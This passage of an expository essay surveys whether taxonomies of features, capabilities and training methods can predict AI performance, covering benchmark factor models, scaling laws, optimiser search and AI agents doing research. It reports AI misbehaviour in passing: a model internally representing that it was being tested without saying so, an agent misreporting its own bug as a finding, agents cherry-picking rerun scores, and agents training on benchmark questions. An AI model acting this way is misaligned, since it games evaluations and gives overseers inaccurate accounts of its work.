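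The best case for prediction from observed features comes from vision. In 2021 Schubert and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors in image networks. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and coarse, blurry patterns on the other, which helps to find an object's edge against an out-of-focus background. In 2023 Ding and colleagues reported neurons in the visual cortex of mice that divide their field of view in a similar way. The match is fairly loose, since one part of a mouse neuron's field responds best to a fixed pattern and the other responds to a texture in any position. Still, researchers described the feature in artificial networks before they described a similar one in mice, which supports the idea that features recur in very different systems. This kind of prediction relies on the expectation that what one visual system learns another may learn too, without a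 gap to fill or an ordering variable.

### Where the field stands

Shi and colleagues reviewed this work in September 2026 and concluded that large dictionaries "do not yet provide a reliable inventory" of a model's features. They assessed fifty questions that researchers had posed in 2022 and 2025. Only two had a clear positive answer, and both concern feasibility. One was whether researchers can run dictionary learning on very large models, which they have now done. Six questions had negative answers, including whether the standard loss is the right one for recovering features and whether an item's label has been shown to describe the model.

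Some researchers think the mistake was to abandon neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. In 2023, Anthropic rated the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions can predict when neurons will be active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

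Neurons would remove one source of instability, because they belong to the network and don't change when someone retrains a dictionary. They could still differ between two networks trained from different seeds. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on how broadly an auditor defines a job and how much weak activity counts.

One idea in the essay could lead to predictions. Cammarata trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small ones have coarser concepts. A single neuron for cars in a small network becomes several neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one. The essay describes these divisions only after the fact, but if they happen in a regular way, a researcher could study the small network and write down which neurons will divide, and into what, before training the large one.

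Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities for more practical reasons. In December 2026 Lindsey said the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less about what they are doing. The team also has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems, and this often requires knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

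One method suited to this work doesn't use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. An auditor can use such a description without knowing what the other features are or whether the list of them is complete.

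## Whether a classification of capabilities can predict performance on new tasks

Capabilities are easier to list than features are. Researchers test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of grading the answers, and record its score. Developers publish dozens of these scores with each major release. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported 43 scores for its model Kimi K2.5 (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026).

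It is easiest to predict from such scores how a new model will do on a familiar benchmark. It is harder to predict how a model will do on a new task that calls for familiar abilities, and hardest to predict an ability that no benchmark measures yet.

### Filling in a table of scores

A table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark would be mostly empty, because nobody has run most benchmarks on most models. If scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, a researcher can estimate the missing scores from the known ones.

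Percentages are awkward for this, since scores bunch up near 0% and 100%. Researchers often convert them to logits:

logit = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the fraction of answers that are correct. A logit of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%, while −1 means 27% and −2 means 12%. Here is an invented example with three models and two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 (50%) | −2 (12%) |
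| Model 2 | 1 (73%) | −1 (27%) |
| Model 3 | 2 (88%) | unknown |

Models 1 and 2 both score 2 logits lower on test B than on test A. If the same is true of model 3, it will score 0 logits on test B, or 50%. Extending a straight line through the first two models' percentages would give 37% instead. Both estimates assume that the pattern in models 1 and 2 holds for model 3.

Real tables usually need more than one number per model. With two factors, the approximation is

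logit of score = d + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂.

Here x₁ and x₂ describe the model, a₁ and a₂ describe how strongly the test depends on each factor, and d describes how easy the test is. A program chooses these numbers to match the known cells as closely as possible, then calculates the empty ones. This method is similar to Mendeleev's averaging of the properties of neighbouring elements, but more elaborate.

The method needs at least a few scores in every row and column. Without any scores for a new test, the program cannot work out d, a₁ or a₂.

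### How many numbers describe a model

Researchers agree that a few factors account for most of the differences between models, but they disagree about how many. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor was correlated with both the reasoning factor (0.51) and the logarithm of a model's size (0.70).

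Studies with larger samples have pointed to a single dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which covers 591 models and 12 tests, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. One factor did not fit the data well enough, so the analysis also included a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors, which explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of their table with no empty cells.

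These answers depend on which models and tests the researchers chose. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a factor analysis needs tests that cover nearly all the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades putting together such tests for people, and AI systems may need different ones.

A strong general factor is also easy to misread. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Abilities can be correlated simply because they all increase over time. Among children aged 4 to 14, for example, height, vocabulary and running speed all increase with age. Language models have also grown larger and been trained more from year to year, so their scores would rise together even if the underlying abilities were largely unrelated. Such a factor would separate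 old models from new ones well but would be much less useful for comparing two models released in the same month.

The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It used this agreement to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

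expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Slopes vary a lot between benchmarks. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the slope is 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, the slope is 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points.

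The index matches the scores on its 39 benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that the index doesn't explain and finds a pattern that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models from others. Lee gives a more recent example in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index restricted to software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 on the maths version.

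### Familiar benchmarks, new models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran the largest test of the table-filling method. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 2,604 of the table's 11,172 cells. Their program, BenchPress, fits two factors to the logits of those scores. When they hid known scores, BenchPress estimated them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

They then tested it on 27 models as if each had just come out, using only scores from before the model's release plus five of its own. The median error was 4.83 points. The test was close to a real forecast because the program had no access to the scores it was estimating. However, the researchers did, and they had compared 84 combinations of methods on a table that included later models, so the error may be slightly lower than it would be in a real forecast.

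A median error of about 5 points is hard to improve on with public data, because the same model's score can vary by 1 to 3 points between runs, and different testing software can shift it by more than 5. An error of that size is also too large to rank the leading models reliably, since their scores are often closer together than that. Errors tend to be larger for models and benchmarks with few similar ones in the table.

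*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) had earlier connected such factors to computing power. Developers normally fit a scaling law by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues used about 100 public models instead. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability, but after allowing for this, the researchers could predict performance on more complex tasks from a few capability factors. For example, they could use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it works as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. GPT-4 had been out for a year by then, so this was a test on existing results.

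Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often it would solve programming problems from a benchmark called HumanEval, based on much smaller models. The researchers sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. People can therefore predict a known capability in a new model before its training ends, at least for tasks where smaller models already had some success.

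### How often the curves fail

Many tasks do not follow such a tidy curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed an earlier experiment that had measured models of several sizes on 46 tasks. They checked whether each task's score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, which is the model's error in predicting unseen text. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed the line closely. On the others, scores either got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

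Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend. Researchers comparing models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, have to choose whether to measure the models' loss on one of those collections or on a third sample. On CoQA, a question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. On another test, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one team's experiment but followed a clean curve in another's, where the questions had more answer choices.

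Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on only two sets of experiments, and the models were small by today's standards, so the 39% figure may not apply to leading models. Still, the tasks and training datasets were well known, so forecasters should expect similar trouble elsewhere.

Keeping the training data fixed removes some of the irregularity. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss have about the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore predict more than an outsider comparing models from several companies. But developers often change their data between models, and they add further training stages that also affect task scores.

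#### Sudden gains

In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities, where small models do no better than chance on a task and larger ones suddenly succeed. If every small model scores zero, a forecaster has no trend from which to predict how larger models will do.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump. For example, a grader might give credit for a sum with a ten-digit answer only if all ten digits are right. If the model has the same chance p of getting each digit right, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰.

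| Each digit right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% has improved a lot, but its score for whole answers has hardly moved. If the researcher graded each digit instead, the progress would be visible early, and the later jump in correct whole answers would be predictable.

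The choice of metric explains some cases of irregular scaling, but not all. In 2024 Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stay near chance until their loss falls below a certain level, even when performance is measured with smoother metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* also concludes that a well-chosen metric reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it.

The dispute matters less to users than to forecasters. Someone who needs the correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits, so for that person the ability does arrive suddenly. A forecaster needs a measurement that changes before the ability appears. Ruan and colleagues had some success with their capability factors. When they plotted several supposedly emergent abilities against these factors, the results followed a smooth S-shaped curve. But the flat beginning of such a curve is hard to measure. On a 200-question test,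 a model that solves 0.2% of problems and one that solves 0.5% will each usually get either no answers right or one.

### New tasks that call for familiar abilities

The table-filling method can't predict results on a new benchmark, because that benchmark's column is empty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by describing the questions themselves. They wrote 18 scales, each rating how much a question demands of one ability or area of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, the natural sciences or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

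One example is a classic puzzle from psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two of the scales cover things that make a question harder without demanding more of any ability. One is for how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and the other is for its volume.

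A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

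For each model, the researchers trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question, a fine-tuned language model and a program based on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. The table gives the chance that each program ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

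| What the prediction uses | New questions from familiar tasks | Tasks withheld from training | Benchmarks withheld from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| Word embeddings | 81% | 74% | 48% |

The demand levels predict performance better than the fine-tuned model does on unfamiliar tasks, though not on familiar ones. On withheld benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average. These results are the best evidence that a classification of capabilities can predict performance on new tasks. A model's average score can't predict which individual questions it will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

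The results were weaker for the models people most want to predict. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, the figure fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 71% on withheld benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 88% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues blame the drop on a shortage of very hard questions and of questions with unusual combinations of demands. They expect broader training data to close the gap, which is plausible but untested. The benchmarks were public and consisted mostly of short questions, and o1 is now about two years old.

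It would be useful to predict which combinations of skills a model can handle without testing each one, much as chemists used the valences of atoms to list possible molecules. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes a theoretical framework by Arora and Goyal in which a fall in loss implies improvement at individual skills and at combinations of them. This gives some reason to expect models to handle untested combinations, but it doesn't show which ones a particular model can handle.

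#### When the new task is a job

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, including designing graphics, building data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt per task and about the same information as a new employee would get. The score is the share of items the model satisfied on a checklist of what Epoch AI expects from its staff.

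In October the index was a good guide to which models would do best. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were close on the index, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both scored 65% on the work tasks.

In November, the index was a poor guide to performance on the work tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two newer models again roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

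The index's formula can convert this miss into index points. Going from 65% to 82% raises the logit by 0.9, which corresponds to about 4 points with a slope like ARC-AGI's and about 11 with a slope like WeirdML's. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. The conversion assumes that checklist scores behave like benchmark scores, and with so few tasks, some of the gap may be chance. Even so, if a single number were enough to predict performance, two models with the same number would do about equally well on every task, and these two did not.

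A second score for "real work" would not necessarily fix this. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but describes it as poor at software engineering. A model's rank seems to depend on which work the tester chooses.

The index also can't predict scores on a new test until some models have taken it, because the test's difficulty isn't known before then. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects as well as a paid professional. At its launch, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Forecasters can use these results to start estimating how later models will do, but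 high scores on older benchmarks would have misled them about the first results.

Someone could try to rate these jobs on the 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues, but the scales may leave out some of the abilities the jobs require. Hong and colleagues describe how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. To avoid this error, a model has to notice that a surprising result comes from its own mistake. The scales include one or two related abilities, such as monitoring one's own thinking, but a short exam question rarely gives a model the chance to make this sort of error.

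### Abilities of a new kind

Factor analysis cannot predict a new kind of ability. The factors come from correlations among existing tests, so they cannot reveal an ability that none of those tests requires. A researcher can add a demand scale for such an ability only after thinking of it.

The most promising attempt to predict what models will learn next is *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It proposes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta. Under this hypothesis, a network either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

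This would explain how smooth scaling laws and sudden gains can exist together. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful in a share of the text proportional to 1/k^b, where b is greater than 1, and every missing skill adds to the loss in proportion to its use. After the network has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

1/(n+1)^b + 1/(n+2)^b + … ≈ n^(−(b−1)) / (b−1).

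If b is 2, this sum is about 0.095 after 10 skills and 0.010 after 100. Learning ten times as many skills therefore cuts the loss by a factor of nearly ten, as in a scaling law, even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on artificial datasets. For real language models, they sorted a model's predictions into skills using gradients, the changes to the weights that would improve each prediction. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law, with about the exponent needed to match how language models scale. They call this finding tentative, and the test is weaker than it may appear because the sorting method affects how many skills there are and how common each one seems.

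Later work supports the idea that average loss can hide sudden improvements. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study in which Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of similar examples. They found sudden improvements on individual groups during training that did not show in the average.

The predicted order of learning is more doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent, when many depend on others. For instance, models learn which words tend to come in pairs before they learn longer sequences. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply what a narrow skill needs. A model could therefore learn a common skill late if that skill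 builds on a rare one.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the hypothesis with a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. If skills develop independently and each takes time in proportion to its rarity, the loss after S training steps is proportional to S^(−(b−1)/b). If they are learned one after another at equal intervals, it is proportional to S^(−(b−1)). With b = 2, ten times as much training would cut the loss by a factor of about 3 if skills develop independently and 10 under the Domino model. The two predictions become hard to tell apart as b approaches 1. The paper finds the Domino exponent closer to published results, but doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

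Even if frequency did determine the order in which models learn skills, a forecaster would still have to list skills that no model has yet, then estimate how often text requires each one and which other skills it depends on. Michaud and colleagues found their skills by sorting the behaviour of a model that had already learned them. None of these methods has so far identified a new kind of ability before a model showed it.

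## How better training methods are found by tables and by trial

Researchers can also classify the methods they use to train networks. In *I-Con*, Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025) showed that more than 23 methods of representation learning share one formula. They arranged the methods in a table and filled one of its empty cells with a new method.

A representation-learning method trains a network to place related items, such as photos of the same animal, close together or in the same group. I-Con describes this with two sets of probabilities. For each item i, p(j|i) is the chance of picking item j as its neighbour according to the training data, and q(j|i) is the same chance according to the network. Training usually adjusts q to match p by minimising

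loss = average over i of Σⱼ p(j|i) × ln(p(j|i) / q(j|i)).

The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when p and q are identical. Suppose a photo has two true neighbours, each with probability 0.5, and one unrelated photo with probability 0. If the network gives the three photos 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence is ln 1.25, or 0.22. If it gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.6.

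The columns of the table are choices of p, and the rows are choices of q. Here is a small part of it.

| What the network treats as neighbours | Data: items a short distance apart | Data: each item's k nearest items | Data: altered copies of one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby points (bell curve) | SNE | SNE with uniform affinities | SimCLR |
| Nearby points (curve with longer tails) | t-SNE | t-SNE with uniform affinities | t-SimCLR |
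| Members of the same cluster | k-means | DCD | **gap** |

SNE and t-SNE draw maps of data, SimCLR learns from cropped or recoloured copies of images, and k-means and DCD sort items into clusters. A method that fills the gap in the table should therefore put altered copies of an image in the same cluster. In MIT News' *“Periodic table of machine learning” could fuel AI discovery*, Mark Hamilton, one of the researchers, says they found the equation "almost by accident", after Alshammari noticed that a clustering method resembled the family of methods that includes SimCLR.

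They tested the new method on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes. The method sorted the photos into clusters without using the labels, based on features from three existing networks. The scores below are the share of photos in the right cluster, after matching clusters to classes in the way that gives the highest score.

| Method | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
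|---|---|---|---|
| TEMI, the previous best | 56.8% | 58.6% | not reported |
| New method, basic version | 55.5% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| New method, full version | 57.8% | 64.8% | 67.5% |

The full version borrows more ideas from elsewhere in the table. One is to replace p with (1 − α)p + α/N, where N is the number of candidate neighbours, to allow for the chance that two apparently unrelated photos belong together. The paper's headline gain is 8%, but it gives no TEMI score for the large network, where it claims the biggest improvement. The gain on the medium network is 6.1 points in the results table but 4.5 in the text, and the gain on the small network is 1 point.

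This is a success for a table with gaps, but it isn't much like the prediction of gallium. Mendeleev arranged measured facts without knowing why they fell into a pattern, while Alshammari and colleagues proved 15 theorems connecting known methods to their equation. Any valid choice of p and q gives a loss that a network can be trained to minimise, so there was little risk that the gap would be empty. The risk was that the new method would work badly, and the table has no scale for estimating its accuracy. I-Con is closer to the valence rules, which can be used to list possible molecules but not to predict which ones will be useful.

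In *Beyond I-Con*, Shone, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the formula itself by replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the difference between p and q. One was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences (0.2 and 0.8 in the example above) and can never exceed 1. A clustering method using total variation scored 65.1% on the medium network and 68.4% on the large one, slightly better than I-Con's method, but only 55.9% on the small one. When the task was learning from labelled images, total variation scored 83.2% and KL divergence 90.0%. The researchers could explain some of these results afterwards, but they had to run the experiments to find out which measure worked best.

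### Searching for architectures and optimisers

Without a table to predict which methods will work, researchers screen many candidates. In the late 2010s, some of the most compute-intensive searches were for architectures, the arrangements of a network's layers. Zoph and colleagues at Google used a program to generate small building blocks and tested each one in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images. The search ran on 500 graphics processors (GPUs) for four days. They then stacked copies of the best block into a larger network, which beat the best published human designs on ImageNet, a bigger task, by 1.2 percentage points. But in 2019 Li and Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as leading architecture-search methods on two standard benchmarks, so the results probably owed much to the researchers' choice of which options to search.

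Researchers have also searched for a better optimiser, the rule that decides how to change each weight after the network makes errors. Language models have usually been trained with AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a replacement among short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They started with 1,000 copies of AdamW. At each step, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

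The researchers tested each program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip, then measuring the model's performance. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but so many were equivalent that only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. The whole project took about 3,000 chip-days. Starting from AdamW helped a lot, much as the Swedish ore had helped BASF. When the researchers instead tested over 2 million random programs, the best was far worse than AdamW.

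The programs also had to work on tasks more than 10,000 times larger than the assay. Chen and colleagues found that the best programs in a search could keep improving on the small tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. In half of their 50 runs, this began early. They therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and simplified those that passed.

The result was Lion, which keeps one running average per weight and moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of an average. A separate term also shrinks the weights slightly. Lion cut the computing needed for one kind of image training to as little as a fifth, and Google adopted it in a system for search advertising. On some large language datasets, it was not significantly better than AdamW.

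*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) later compared eleven optimisers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, tuning each one separately. Optimisers that treat each weight individually, including Lion, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. Many earlier papers had claimed a twofold speedup, but often against a badly tuned AdamW. Changing just the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, made one widely copied AdamW recipe twice as fast.

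The best optimisers in this comparison treat a layer's weights as a matrix. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. One of them, Muon, came from a public contest to train a small language model quickly, where it cut training time by 21%, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Moonshot AI used a variant to train its much larger Kimi K2, so Muon is at least usable at full scale. But Muon's gain in the contest was a poor predictor of its gain elsewhere, and two other matrix methods overtook it when the models trained on eight times the usual amount of data.

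*OPTScientist* (2026) searches for new optimisers using several AI agents and a restricted programming language that rules out many invalid programs while still allowing new mechanisms. The restricted language reduces wasted tests, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a test that predicts results on large models.

### Making small tests reliable

The most common kind of screening in machine learning is the hyperparameter sweep. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. A team trains many copies of a small model with different settings to find the best settings for a large model, but in the usual set-up these often don't transfer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a simple network whose best learning rate changed by a factor of about ten as its width, the number of units per layer, rose from 256 to 8,192.

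A very small network shows why. With n hidden units and an input of 1, its output is

v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ,

where the u's are the weights of the first layer and the v's are the weights of the second. At the start, a typical u is about 1, a typical v is about 1/√n, and their signs are random, so the terms mostly cancel and the output is around 1. One training step adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ, where θ depends on the error. That adds θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) to the output, or about θn, because squares can't cancel. If θ is 0.01, the output changes by about 2.6 at width 256 and by about 82 at width 8,192.

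Dividing every learning rate by n would prevent this jump, but the first layer would then hardly learn, because the amount its updates add to the output would fall from about θ to θ/n. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, corrects each layer separately. Here it divides the second layer's learning rate by n, multiplies the first layer's by n, and starts the v's at about 1/n. Each layer's updates then change the output by about θ at any width.

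With μP, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same from the narrowest network to the widest. The researchers then tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much computation as the main training run. The new model did better overall than the published GPT-3 of that size and was comparable to one twice as large. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new model also used a different form of attention (the part of the network that relates words to one another) and more precise arithmetic. In a separate test with BERT, training failed when the small model's settings were copied without μP.

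μP seems to be the clearest case in which theory has made small-scale screening more reliable. BASF's small reactors did not reveal the problem with the larger ones because the steel that held the pressure was cooler in the small reactors. With μP, engineers can adjust a network's set-up so that the relevant quantity stays the same at every size. This requires a theory of how fast the network's layers change, but not of what the network learns. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a notable achievement of deep learning theory.

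Even so, the theory only partly explains its own success. It implies that the best settings stop changing as networks become extremely wide, but *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out that it doesn't predict how soon. In practice, they stop changing at widths where the network's error is still falling. Otherwise, the small test would need almost as much computing as the full training run.

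μP also doesn't cover every setting or every kind of scaling. *Tensor Programs V* warns that settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, don't transfer well. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP helps mainly early in training unless engineers adjust weight decay too, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) notes that the method doesn't directly cover larger amounts of data.

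Developers also use small models to choose training data, though no comparable theory supports this practice. In 2024 Liu and colleagues trained 512 models of just 1 million weights, each on a different mixture of text sources, and fitted a formula relating the mixture to the loss. They used the formula to pick a mixture for a model 1,000 times larger, and it was the best of the 64 they tried at that size. In 2025 Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 collections of text. When one collection was better than another for models with 150 million weights, it was also better at 1 billion weights about 80% of the time. That is useful for discarding bad data, but the test covered only a roughly sevenfold increase in size, and leading models are far larger than 1 billion weights.

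### Language models as experimenters

In most of these searches, people or simple random changes supply the candidates. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses language models to generate them. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones can be rewritten in the next round. The user normally supplies the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system keeps a varied population so that one early success doesn't displace all the other programs.

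Google has used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres and to speed up kernels, the low-level routines that run on its chips. Google reported that one new kernel was 23% faster and shortened the training of its Gemini models by 1%. The transfer problem largely disappears here because engineers can time a kernel on the hardware that will run it. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts still spent many months working out how to state their goals so that AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions. Open-source versions also exist, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

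More recent agents also choose the experiments. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect had 18 AI models compete to train a language model of 124 million weights in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. After nearly nine days with eight GPUs, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. The winning ideas all resembled existing ones, and Prime Intellect says they may not help with larger models.

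The agents mostly found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker agents often dropped an idea after one bad run or after a bug they had introduced themselves. Stronger agents repeated borderline tests and retried old failures when the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together. A search that keeps only single improvements would miss such pairs.

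Agents did much worse when they had to invent a method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, to develop a new technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's improvement seems to have come from methods it already knew.

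Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores, which can raise the reported score even when the training method is no better. If chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. Prime Intellect had guarded against this by requiring eight runs from fixed starting points and judging their mean. Owen and Bye had to check the agents' work to find the inflated gains, which they then excluded.

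Newer models, which probably knew about SDPO from their training data, scored higher but still failed to match it, which suggests that coming up with the idea is not the only obstacle. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes research tasks with easily verified results, where agents have made progress, from open-ended research, where they still struggle. An agent can screen thousands of candidates only if it has a good measure of success, and open-ended research includes working out what that measure should be.

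### Screening for safe behaviour

A score can also rise for the wrong reason when the test is sound. *ImportAI 449* describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve existing language models. The best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for human teams. Some agents trained their models on the benchmark's questions. A developer who kept the highest-scoring model might choose one that had memorised the answers.

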